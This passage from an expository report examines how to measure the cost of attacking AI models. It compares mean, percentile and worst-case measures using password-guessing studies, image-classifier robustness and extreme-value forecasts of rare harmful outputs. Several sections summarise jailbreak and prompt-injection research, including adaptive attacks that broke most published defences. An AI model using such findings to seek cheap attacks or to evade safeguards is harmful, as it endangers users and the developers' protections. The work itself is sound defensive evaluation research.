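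Even the 2.8-fold rise is hard to interpret, because a bigger model uses more computation to answer any question, including an attacker's. The total also includes computation by the judge, a separate model of 8 billion parameters that decides whether each reply is harmful. By the paper's formula, the smallest Qwen2.5 model needs at most about 0.3 TFLOPs to answer a query, so ten queries would account for at most about 3 of the 8.2 TFLOPs. The judge must account for the rest, which an attacker who read the replies himself wouldn't need.

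The template attack reached a 50% success rate at the lowest cost for all nine models that faced all three attacks. Another attack can have the lowest cost at other success rates. Against Qwen3-4B, for example, only the rewriting attack passed 90% within ten queries. The evaluator should therefore find the lowest-cost attack family separately for each success rate, and leave out families that the attacker in question can't use, such as a gradient attack on a model that the developer keeps private.

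### Guesswork

Researchers who study passwords had this dispute about averages and low tails long before language models existed. Their attack cost is the number of guesses an attacker makes before hitting on the right password. An attacker who knows how common each password is will try the most common one first, then the next, and so on. If p₁ is the share of users with the most common password, p₂ the share with the second, and so on, the mean number of guesses is

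G = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + …

Guesswork, the average number of guesses needed to find a password, corresponds to mean cost. Min-entropy, at the other extreme, depends only on the most common password. It equals −log₂ p₁, where pᵢ is the share of users with the i-th most common password, so if one user in 64 has the most common one, the min-entropy is 6 bits. Partial guessing measures fall between these two and give the work needed to break a chosen share α of accounts. The simplest is the smallest number of guesses per account that opens a share α of them, which is a percentile of the cost distribution. The matching success rate for an attacker who makes β guesses per account is p₁ + p₂ + … + p_β.

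For years many people used a fourth measure, Shannon entropy. It is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a password if each question can be about any set of passwords, such as "is it one of these million?" Bonneau (2012), in *The science of guessing*, objects that an attacker can only ask about one password at a time.

*Guessing and Entropy* (Massey, 1994) shows that high entropy guarantees a high mean number of guesses, G, since G is at least 2^H/4 + 1 whenever the entropy H is 2 bits or more. The mean can also be high when entropy is low. Massey's proof gives nearly everyone the same password and spreads the remaining users over an enormous list. By lengthening the list, he can bring the entropy as close to zero as he likes while keeping the mean as high as he likes.

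In a small version of this construction, 99.8% of users on website X have the same password, and the other 0.2% pick at random from a million others. On website Y, everyone picks at random from 2,001 passwords.

| Measure | Site X | Site Y |
|---|---|---|
| Guesswork (mean guesses) | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| Min-entropy | 0.003 bits | 11 bits |
| Accounts that open at the first guess | 99.8% | 0.05% |
| Guesses per account to open half of accounts | 1 | 1,001 |
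| Guesses per account to open 99.9% of accounts | 500,001 | 1,999 |

The two sites have equal guesswork, but almost all accounts on site X are easy to open, and two users in every thousand produce nearly all of its mean. If those two picked from ten million passwords instead of one million, the mean would rise to 10,001, but the other 998 users would be no safer. Site X is more secure only against an attacker who insists on opening nearly every account.

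Something similar happens with real passwords. In 2009 attackers leaked 32 million passwords from the gaming website RockYou. According to Bonneau, just over twenty of the site's users seem to have chosen random 128-bit strings, which raises the average number of guesses needed per account to at least 2^106. At a trillion guesses a second, that would take more than two trillion years. Trying only the site's most common password would have opened nearly 1% of the accounts.

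In 2000 John Pliam proved a stronger result about partial guessing. *Exploring Marginal Guesswork with the Theorem of Berry-Esséen* (Glaser, 2025) restates it as the claim that entropy alone sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of guesses needed to succeed with a given probability below 100%. Site X has an entropy of only about 0.06 bits, but opening 99.9% of its accounts takes half a million guesses. Conversely, if half of all users share a password and the rest have random 100-bit strings, the entropy is 51 bits, but one guess per account opens half of the accounts.

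Bonneau adds that mean guesswork also sets no lower limit on the work needed to guess only a share of accounts, so a model with a high mean attack cost can still have arbitrarily low costs at the low percentiles. The work needed for one share of accounts also sets no upper limit on the work needed for a larger share. A model's 5th-percentile cost could be $10 and its 10th-percentile cost could be $11 or $11 million.

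Glaser finds that entropy works better when combined with a measure of how much the passwords' information content varies. Together, the two give an approximate formula for the number of guesses needed to reach a fixed probability of success. The formula is asymptotic, so it might be inaccurate for a small or irregular set of attack costs.

### Seventy million passwords

With Yahoo!'s cooperation, Bonneau then measured these quantities using data collected from 69,301,337 users as they logged in over 48 hours in May 2011. The system scrambled every password with a secret key that he could not recover afterwards, so he could count how many users had the same password without learning what it was.

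To compare the measures, he converted each into bits. A result of 10 bits means that the passwords are as hard for that attacker to guess as if everyone had picked at random from 2^10, or 1,024, possibilities.

| What the attacker does | Strength | Equivalent number of equally likely passwords |
|---|---|---|
| Makes one guess per account (min-entropy) | 6.5 bits | about 90 |
| Makes ten guesses per account | 9.1 bits | about 550 |
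| Guesses until a quarter of accounts are open | 17.6 bits | about 200,000 |
| Guesses until half of accounts are open | 21.6 bits | about 3.2 million |

The most common password belonged to 1.08% of users, and ten guesses per account would have opened about 1.8% of accounts. The four figures in the last column describe the same passwords but differ by a factor of about 35,000.

The last two rows use a measure that Bonneau introduced. It is the average number of guesses per account for an attacker who gives up on an account after a fixed number of guesses, set just high enough to break into the desired share of accounts. Apart from the conversion to bits, the calculation is the same as for compute to 50% risk, with guesses in place of computation. Bonneau shows that, for shares up to one half, this measure never differs from the plain percentile by more than 1 bit, a factor of two.

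For an attacker who has to go through the login page, Bonneau bases the cutoff on websites' limits on wrong guesses. He uses a limit of ten, which usability studies had recommended, though an American federal guideline allowed three and many sites had no limit. An attacker who has stolen the password database can guess on his own machines for as long as he likes, so there is no such limit to use as a cutoff. Bonneau suggests breaking half the accounts as a possible benchmark, but argues that each share of accounts describes a fundamentally different attack and that only the whole curve gives a complete picture.

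The choice of level also affected comparisons between real groups. Passwords leaked from the gaming site Battlefield Heroes were slightly stronger than Yahoo!'s against an attacker limited to ten guesses per account, at 9.8 bits, but slightly weaker against one trying to break half of the accounts, at 20.0 bits. Customers of Yahoo!'s online shop, who had stored a payment card, scored 10.5 bits against ten guesses, compared with 9.1 for all users. At half of accounts, Bonneau could not distinguish their passwords from everyone else's. Storing a card seems to have steered people away from the very worst passwords, an effect the 50% figure alone would not have shown.

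All these figures assume an attacker who knows exactly how common each password is. Real attackers use programs that approximate the order from most to least common. Ur, Segreti and colleagues tested how much the choice of program matters in *Measuring Real-World Accuracies and Biases in Modeling Password Guessability* (2015). They ran four kinds of guessing program and also paid a professional firm to attack most of the same sets of passwords. Of the passwords users chose under strict rules, one popular program guessed about 2% with its default settings and 30% with an expert's settings.

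No single program was a good substitute for the professionals. The researchers got a realistic but cautious estimate, at least up to 100 trillion guesses, by taking the fewest guesses any of the four programs needed for each password. By that measure, 30% of the strict-rule passwords were cracked within 100 billion guesses. One program alone needed nearly a trillion guesses to crack that many, and another needed more than ten trillion.

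Taking the minimum cost for each target is a stricter test than using the attack family with the lowest overall cost, because different attacks succeed on different targets. The minimum understates the attacker's cost a little, since he doesn't know beforehand which attack will succeed first. But he can run all four in parallel for at most four times the minimum.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, found the same thing with language models, even within one family of attack. The best single configuration failed on some requests where other variants of the same attack succeeded, so a developer who patches the model against that configuration may leave those requests exposed. Maple et al. recommend reporting the combined success of the tested variants alongside the usual success rate.

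### What carries over to AI models

The mathematics carries over without any change, because nothing in it depends on what the attacker is guessing.

Attacking a closed model differs from attacking a downloaded one much as guessing passwords at a login page differs from guessing them on a stolen database. The developer of a closed model sees every query and can cut off a suspicious account, just as a website can lock an account after ten wrong guesses. Someone who has downloaded a model can attack it on their own computers without that limit. For a closed model, the developer's limits therefore suggest a natural budget at which to report the success rate.

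Attackers can prepare on other targets for both passwords and models, though perhaps not equally well. Bonneau found that using a general list of common passwords, instead of one tailored to the users' language, made guessing at most 2.2 times less efficient. The attacks that Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared on a small open model succeeded on 99% of requests against that model and on 15% against Qwen3-8B. They tested one attack method on one pair of small models, so the gap could be much narrower for others.

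The low tail is much harder to measure for models than for passwords. A weak password is by definition a common one, so even a modest sample contains plenty of examples. Bonneau calculates that about 16,000 users are enough to estimate the min-entropy to within 0.1 bits. He couldn't estimate guesswork even with 69 million users, because 42.5% of them had a password that nobody else in the sample had. With models, cheap successful attacks are rare, and the evaluator has no list of possible attacks in order of cost, so he may never try the one that works for $1.

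A share of accounts also differs from a share of attack trials. When an attacker breaks into 1% of a website's accounts, the other 99% stay protected, but if 1% of trials produce a universal jailbreak, the first person to find one can pass it on to anyone. Timm and colleagues point out that a hundred successes may be minor variants of a single jailbreak, in which case finding the first is harder than the average cost per jailbreak suggests. One half may be a sensible benchmark for a stolen password database, but it is far too high for an attack that only one person has to find.

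## Minimum cost and worst-case robustness

A defender who can't accept even one successful attack may want to replace percentiles with the minimum cost, which is the lowest cost of any successful attack. This is the worst case for the defender, but people use "worst case" for three quantities that can differ greatly.

### Three meanings of "worst case"

The observed minimum is the lowest cost of any successful trial an evaluator ran. The true minimum is the lowest cost of any attack that would succeed, whether or not anyone has found it. Some people also use "worst case" to mean a very low percentile, such as the cost at or below which one trial in a thousand succeeds.

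The observed minimum depends on how many trials the evaluator ran. In the earlier example of ten trials it was $3, and more trials could lower it but never raise it. The effect can be large for a model like B, which breaks for $1 in 2% of trials and for $200 in the rest. An evaluator who runs ten trials on B has an 82% chance of missing the $1 breaks and reporting a minimum of $200. An evaluator who runs a hundred will usually find one and report $1. A developer can therefore make a model's minimum look better by testing it less, and comparing the minimums of two models makes sense only if evaluators attacked both equally hard.

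The lowest attack cost observed so far is only an upper bound on the true minimum. If somebody has broken a model for $3, the cheapest attack costs at most $3, but it could cost one cent.

Extra trials make a percentile more precise without steadily lowering it. But the percentile applies only to the evaluator's own attack method, and no number of trials will reveal an attack that this method never produces. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, refused almost every direct request but complied when attacked with one simple strategy. An evaluator who sent it a million direct requests would have measured their success rate very accurately without discovering that strategy.

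### Smallest perturbations and robust accuracy

Researchers settled much of the vocabulary of worst-case robustness while studying image classifiers, which assign a label such as "cat" or "truck" to a picture. In the early 2010s they found that tiny pixel changes, often too small for a person to notice, could make an accurate classifier give the wrong label. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. Its size corresponds to attack cost for language models, since a classifier is more robust if the attacker has to make a larger change.

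Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, gave a formal definition for a classifier with two labels. The classifier computes a score f(x) for an image x, and the sign of the score decides the label. The smallest perturbation that changes the label has size

Δ(x) = min ‖r‖ subject to f(x) · f(x + r) ≤ 0.

Here r is the list of changes to the pixel values, and ‖r‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The product is negative when the two scores have opposite signs. The robustness of the whole classifier is E[Δ(x)], the mean of Δ(x) over images.

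This definition takes a minimum over perturbations and then a mean over images. Fawzi and colleagues contrast it with the margin of a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example, so it takes a minimum over images as well as over perturbations. If four images lie at distances 1, 7, 8 and 8 from the boundary, the mean distance is 6 and the margin is 1.

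A minimum over images depends heavily on which images the evaluator includes. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) points out that removing the single worst example from a test set would probably change the worst-case figure. In the example above, removing it would raise the minimum margin from 1 to 7. The mean also shifts with the proportion of easy and hard images, but it would rise only from 6 to about 7.7.

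The more common measure today is robust accuracy. The evaluator fixes a limit on the size of the perturbation and reports the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly whatever an attacker does within that limit. This is 100% minus the attack success rate at a stated budget, with the budget measured as perturbation size. An image that the classifier gets wrong without any attack counts as a failure.

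Robust accuracy is the field's standard worst-case measure, but it is partly an average. It takes the worst case over perturbations for each image and then averages over the images. The general formula uses a loss ℓ, a number that is higher the more wrong the classifier's answer is:

E[ max ℓ(h(x + δ), y) ].

The maximum covers every permitted perturbation δ, and the expectation covers images x with their correct labels y. The classifier is h.

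Taking the worst case over images as well would make the measure useless, because any classifier that mislabels even one unaltered image would score zero. Averaging over images also makes sense because in these studies the attacker controls the perturbation but not which picture the camera takes.

An evaluator of language models could similarly find the lowest-cost attack on each harmful request and then average those costs over requests. This measure is appropriate for an attacker who needs one particular answer. An attacker who would accept any harmful answer can also choose the request, so the evaluator should then take the minimum over both requests and attacks.

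### Between the average and the worst case

A very low percentile can be far from the true minimum. Fawzi and colleagues also define robustness to random noise as the largest amount of noise that changes the label with probability at most ε. For a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results, this amount exceeds the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of pixel values. This is because random noise spreads over d directions and only one of them changes the score.

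Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 values. For a linear classifier on these images, the factor is about 24 when ε is 1% and about 9 when ε is one in a billion, so an evaluator could try a billion random perturbations and still overestimate the minimum about ninefold.

Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case* (2021), proposed a scale that runs from the average to the maximum. For one image and a random perturbation δ, their measure is the q-norm of the loss:

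(E[ ℓ(h(x + δ), y)^q ])^(1/q).

The q-norm is the average loss at q = 1. Higher values of q give more weight to the largest losses, and as q goes to infinity the q-norm approaches the maximum loss. If 99 of 100 perturbations produce a loss of 0.1 and one produces a loss of 10, the q-norm is about 0.2 at q = 1, 6.3 at q = 10 and 9.5 at q = 100.

Rice and colleagues measured three classifiers on CIFAR-10. One was trained normally, one on images with random noise, and one with adversarial training, in which an attack program perturbs the training images to do as much damage as it can. Lower figures are better.

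| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The adversarially trained classifier ranks last at q = 1, second at q = 10 and first from q = 100 upwards. For the other two classifiers, the figure is far below the loss an attack can cause, even at q = 1,000.

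The measure is also hard to estimate at high values of q, because random samples seldom include the high-loss perturbations that matter most. For the ordinary classifier at q = 1,000, plain random sampling gave 1.216, while the 4.991 in the table comes from a method that steers the sampling towards high losses.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, object that q has no clear meaning. Nobody can say what a good score at q = 100 guarantees. They propose a tolerance level ρ instead, and count an image as robust if

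P[ h(x + δ) ≠ y ] ≤ ρ.

At ρ = 1%, an image passes if at least 99% of random perturbations leave its label correct. The classifier's score is the share of images that pass. For losses in general, the measure is a percentile, the smallest loss that random perturbations exceed with probability at most ρ. Percentiles are difficult to train on, so the researchers train classifiers to reduce the average loss over the worst share ρ of perturbations, which investors call conditional value at risk.

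They want to avoid the accuracy that adversarial training sacrifices on ordinary images to guard against a few rare perturbations. They prove that this sacrifice can be avoided in a simple case, where the data form two bell-shaped clouds and the classifier is linear. For any fixed tolerance above zero, even one bad perturbation in a trillion, the extra error from demanding robustness shrinks towards zero as the number of values in an image grows, but it does not when the tolerance is exactly zero.

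Their results on CIFAR-10 show the same split in practice. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Training | Correct on unaltered images | Pass at ρ = 1% | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The new method beats adversarial training by six points on the tolerance measure, but its classifier gets over 99% of images wrong against an attacker. Whether this matters depends on where the perturbations come from, since natural ones, such as rain on a camera lens, aren't chosen to cause errors.

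Neither measure has replaced robust accuracy. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) lists 15 papers since 2019 that estimate a probabilistic measure. Ten use the plain probability that a random perturbation leaves the label unchanged. Only Robey and colleagues' own paper uses their percentile, and none uses the q-norm.

A larger comparison has since cast doubt on the training method too. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 229 classifiers and found that adversarial training usually produces better probabilistic robustness than methods designed for it. In one CIFAR-10 test, 98.01% of images passed at ρ = 1% after adversarial training, compared with 92.56% after training in the style of Robey and colleagues.

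Much of this disagreement comes from which images the researchers include in the denominator. Zhang and colleagues count only the images that a classifier labels correctly before any perturbation, and they suggest that Robey and colleagues' code was inconsistent because it also counted images that were already mislabeled. Dividing the figures in the table above by accuracy on unaltered images gives about 94% for Robey and colleagues' method and 98% for adversarial training, which reverses the ranking and makes the two papers' results nearly match.

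A measure of attack cost seems better if it includes images that the classifier already gets wrong, provided they count as failures. The attack cost for these images is zero, so leaving them out discards the lowest values.

### The case for the worst case

Zhao's guide recommends the worst-case view for malicious settings and the probabilistic view for benign ones. The argument for treating attackers differently from benign conditions such as bad weather is based on how attackers behave.

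Attackers look for the weak point of the particular defence they face, so a test that doesn't do the same can be badly wrong. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined twelve published defences for language models, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injections, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near 0%. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and devoted substantial resources to them, the success rate exceeded 90% for most of the twelve, which suggests that the original figures mainly reflected the first evaluators' choice of attacks.

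Nasr and colleagues assumed a large budget because they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. Their results therefore don't measure the cost of breaking each one. One of the twelve defences could cost a hundred times as much to break as another, and both would be reported simply as broken.

The minimum also leaves out the cost of searching, which complicates the case for using it. Even an attacker who restarts against model B spends $50 on average to find a successful attack that costs $1. The minimum is the cost to someone who already knows which attempt will work, so it fits a person who copies a known attack much better than the person who discovers it.

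An average or percentile also describes the mix of attacks that the evaluator sampled, but attackers can choose a different mix. Robey and colleagues' classifier passed the test for random perturbations on 88.55% of images, yet an attack program found a damaging perturbation for nearly all of them.

This premise is hard to dispute, but it supports taking the worst case only over what an attacker controls, and an average over the rest. An attacker does not control which picture the camera takes, which words a language model randomly samples, or how skilled he is. Robust accuracy has this form, as did the work factor used by earlier cryptographers.

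Finally, one success can be enough for an attacker. A universal jailbreak works on many requests, and one successful prompt injection may leak a private file, which can't be undone. This premise depends more on the attacker than the other premises do. It fails for an attacker who needs thousands of separate successes and has to pay for each, and the average cost matters more in that case.

Where all three premises hold, a defender should care about the lowest-cost attack that the adversary can find. Nasr and colleagues go further and say that what matters is how well a defence holds up against the strongest possible attacker, with no artificial limit on computation.

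### Objections to the minimum

Testing can't measure the true minimum cost of an attack. Nasr and colleagues write that when a defence survives a test, the test has only failed to prove that the defence is broken. Such a failure can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier in the style of Robey and colleagues, and it labelled 41.79% of images correctly under a standard attack with 10 steps. With 20 steps the figure fell to 33.45%, and under a different attack it was 0%. An evaluator who had tried only the standard attack would have reported that a third of the images were safe.

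For small image classifiers, researchers can calculate exactly the smallest perturbation that changes the label, but the calculation is too slow for large networks. Other methods aim to certify a radius within which no perturbation changes the label, which gives a lower bound on the true minimum. Any such proof needs an exact description of what the attacker may do, such as changing each colour value by at most 8 steps. An attacker can send a language model any text, so it is hard to see what the equivalent description would be.

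Even if evaluators could measure the true minimum, it might not distinguish one model from another. If any single message jailbreaks a model, the minimum is one query. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, so the true minimum is probably a few queries for all of them. Ciphers have the same problem, because a lucky attacker can guess any key on the first try. The minimum in dollars or hours also falls to almost nothing for any model once someone publishes a working attack.

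A more practical objection is that many systems never face a determined attacker. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), argue that most companies shouldn't pay for robust models, and they support this with a break-even calculation. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that a company gives up by making the model robust. Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, so its error rate is

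(1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + pA.

The robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs, so its error rate is 1 − A + z. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is worth having only when z is less than pA. With an accuracy A of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, z must be below 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate. The extra cost of training the robust model lowers the limit on z further.

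Real robust models often fall well short of this standard. In Robey and colleagues' tests, adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 94.38% to 84.38%. By this formula, that loss is worthwhile only if more than about one input in ten is an attack. The formula also overstates the robust model's benefit, since that model still got more than half of the images wrong under attack.

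The required accuracy falls quickly, however, if attacks cost more than ordinary errors. If a successful attack costs ten times as much, the robust model in the example with 1% attacks needs an accuracy of only about 86%. If it costs a hundred times as much, about 47% is enough. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. For instance, a bank can often recover a loan it approved by mistake, but not money that a fraudster has already moved abroad.

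Raff and colleagues also argue that cheaper measures are often enough, such as requiring a credit card to sign up or checking a random sample of the model's decisions. In one of their cases, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past face recognition at a Chinese government tax office and obtained $77 million. They would have required fingerprints or in-person registration, which would have made the robustness of the face recognition much less important.

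Raff and colleagues make exceptions to their advice. They recommend that governments and banks work on robustness, as well as commercially successful suppliers of models that other companies build on. The leading developers of language models surely belong to the last group. Raff and colleagues also concede that an adversary with enough time and resources will eventually succeed.

The calculation's main weakness is that it treats the share of attacks as fixed. Attackers respond to prices, so a system that nobody attacks while attacks are expensive may be attacked often once they become cheap. A company that follows the advice still needs to know roughly what an attack on its system costs, because that helps determine how many attacks to expect.

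### A worst case within a budget

Cryptographers avoid most of these difficulties by limiting the attacker's computation. As Nasr and colleagues explain, formal definitions of security typically cover every attacker who stays within a stated limit. An attacker could still succeed with a lucky guess, but the defender only has to show that no attacker within the limit has more than a negligible chance of succeeding.

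An evaluator of AI models can do something similar by reporting the highest success rate that any attack method reaches within a budget b:

W(b) = max F_m(b).

The maximum covers all methods m the evaluator is willing to consider, and F_m is the cost curve under method m. The budget has to include the cost of searching, and a method includes any rule for giving up and starting again.

If model B's cheap breaks are due to chance and new attempts cost nothing extra to set up, an attacker who restarts after each dollar has a 64% chance of breaking B with $50, so W($50) is 64%. For model A, which costs between $80 and $120 to break, W($50) is 0%. At $100, the figures are 87% for B and 50% for A, and at $150 they are 95% and 100%. A is therefore more robust against budgets below about $116, and B is more robust above that. On the basis of single trials, the switch came at $80.80, which made B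 look robust against attackers who could break it most of the time.

W(b) avoids several of the earlier problems. Unlike the mean, it doesn't change if the evaluator adds hopeless strategies to the test. A one-query jailbreak that nobody has found doesn't reduce the attack cost to one query, because the cost includes finding it. A company that expects only casual attackers can use W(b) at a small budget, and a bank or a government can use it at a large one.

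But W(b) is still only as reliable as the list of attack methods it covers. On a selected set of tasks, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 entrants in a contest collectively succeeded on every task. An evaluator who relied on the search alone would have reported nearly a third of those tasks as safe. FAR.AI's $14,000 result has the right form because it states a budget, but it omits the adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues consider essential.

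The scale is also different. Breaking a good cipher would take more computation than anyone has. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure in this sense if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can defeat it in 24 hours. They are right about the word "secure", but a day on a cluster still takes far more resources than ten minutes at a keyboard, and some attackers don't have them.

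## How the cheapest attack falls as attempts multiply

An evaluator may run a few hundred trials on a model that the public will later attack a million times, so attackers will probably find a cheaper successful attack than the evaluator did. How much cheaper depends on the shape of the cost curve F(c), the share of trials that succeed at cost c or less.

### The minimum of n trials

A single trial costs more than c with probability 1 − F(c). The cheapest of n trials costs more than c only if all n of them do. If the trials are independent, their probabilities multiply:

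P(minimum > c) = (1 − F(c))^n.

For model B, which breaks for $1 in 2% of trials and for $200 in the rest, the formula gives the 13% chance that a hundred trials include no $1 break. It also relates the minimum cost to the percentiles. An evaluator has an even chance of seeing an attack from the cheapest 1% after 69 trials, and from the cheapest 0.01% after about 6,900. Concern about the cheapest of a million attacks is therefore concern about roughly the cheapest 0.0001%.

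Two more hypothetical models show that the mean is a poor guide to how fast the minimum cost falls as attempts increase. Model C costs anything from $0 to $1,000 to break, with every amount equally likely, so F(c) = c/1,000. Model D has the same range, but cheap breaks are rarer, with F(c) = (c/1,000)². The expected minimum over n attempts is the area under the curve (1 − F(c))^n, which is $1,000/(n + 1) for Model C.

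| Trials | Expected minimum, model C | Expected minimum, model D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | $500 | $667 |
| 10 | $91 | $270 |
| 100 | $9.90 | $88 |
| 1,000 | $1.00 | $28 |
| 10,000 | $0.10 | $8.86 |

D's mean attack cost is only a third higher than C's, but its expected minimum over 10,000 trials is 89 times as high. The minimums differ so much more because one trial in a thousand breaks C for $1 or less, compared with one in a million for D.

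The ranking of two models can also reverse as trials accumulate. Model A, which costs between $80 and $120 to break, has a lower expected minimum cost than model B for up to 45 trials and a higher one after that.

Like model B's $1 breaks, these minimum costs leave out the money spent on failed trials. An attacker who stopped every trial against model C at ten cents would need about 10,000 trials and spend about $1,000 per success, twice what he would spend per success if he finished each trial. The ten-cent figure matters when 10,000 people each make one attempt, because one of them will probably succeed for ten cents.

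### Extreme-value theory

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that studies the largest or smallest of many measurements. Engineers use it to estimate the worst flood in a thousand years from a few decades of river records. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, concerns the maximum of many independent draws from one distribution. If the distribution of that maximum, suitably rescaled, approaches a fixed shape as the number of draws grows, the shape must belong to one of three families.

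The Gumbel family covers distributions with no fixed upper limit whose upper tail thins out roughly exponentially or faster, such as the bell curve, as well as the somewhat heavier lognormal. The Fréchet family covers heavier tails that thin out only as a power, such as that of large fortunes, so the record keeps growing by big steps. The Weibull family covers distributions with a fixed upper limit whose tail shrinks roughly as a power of the distance to that limit.

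The same theorem applies to minima if all the signs are reversed. Attack cost has a lower limit, since nobody can pay less than nothing, so the Weibull family is the natural candidate. Suppose that close to zero the cost curve behaves like F(c) ≈ k·c^a, where k and a are constants. For large n,

P(minimum > c) ≈ (1 − k·c^a)^n ≈ exp(−n·k·c^a),

which is a Weibull distribution. The typical minimum then shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/a). For model C, a is 1, and ten times as many trials divide the minimum by ten. For model D, a is 2, and ten times as many trials divide it by only 3.2. If the cheapest possible attack costs more than nothing, as with the $80 floor of model A, the same formula describes the distance from the floor.

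A lower limit on cost does not guarantee that the minimum follows a Weibull distribution. Lognormal costs are always positive, but the probability of a cost below c shrinks faster than any power of c as c approaches zero, so their minimum belongs to the Gumbel family. Real costs are also discrete, because an attacker can't send half a query. If some share of trials succeeds on the first query, the minimum soon reaches one query as trials accumulate and stays there.

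The exponent a is hard to estimate in practice because only the few cheapest successes carry information about it. The mean and median carry none. With the ten trials of the earlier example, an evaluator could not tell a curve like C's from one like D's, although the lowest cost among 10,000 attackers would be very different for the two.

### Forecasting the riskiest query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to make such forecasts for real language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, using probabilities instead of costs. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for a chemical weapon. A query with a probability of one in a thousand takes a thousand attempts on average, so the query with the highest probability has the lowest cost.

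They forecast three quantities for a model that will receive n queries:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer if the model answers each query once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

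The aggregate risk, which is the chance that at least one query succeeds, can be much higher than the worst-query risk. If each of 10,000 queries has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding, the worst-query risk is 0.01% and no query comes near the threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

The forecasting method takes four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in a small evaluation set.
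2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and has no upper limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line. The score that one query in n exceeds is −(log n + b)/a.

The straight line comes from the Gumbel family, whose upper tail is exponential. The line means that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that the riskiest query in a hundred typically has a probability of one in 100 million, and the riskiest in a thousand has one in 10,000. In base 10, −log p has halved from 8 to 4. Extending the line gives one in 100 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and one in 10 for the riskiest of 100,000. An evaluator who sent each of the first thousand queries once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

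Jones and colleagues defend choosing the Gumbel family partly by analogy. A language model's prediction error falls as a power of the computation used to train it, and they suggest that searching through more queries resembles more training. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but experiments are needed to show whether it works.

In the main test, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual training to refuse wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers sent these to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, which had not been trained to act as assistants. They mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because they could compute it without sampling answers. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison,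 they also used a log-normal model, which fits one bell curve to all the scores and estimates the extremes from it.

| Quantity | Average error, Gumbel-tail fit | Average error, log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so 1.7 means a forecast was typically wrong by a factor of about 50, and 2.4 by a factor of about 250. A forecast that is too low makes a model seem safer than it is. The Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal forecasts.

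The average error was a factor of 50, but the Gumbel-tail forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method usually works fairly well but sometimes fails badly, and a reader can't tell from a single forecast which has happened. Increasing the evaluation set from 100 queries to 1,000 cut the average error by 0.68 powers of ten.

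The researchers also ran a smaller and more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers per query and checking each for useful content. The average error in this test was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. They did not test attackers who adjust their queries to the model's replies, or deployments where the kinds of queries differ from those in the evaluation.

### Dangers missing from the sample

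The forecast did worse in a later test on real users' prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that any one prompt would produce an answer beginning with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

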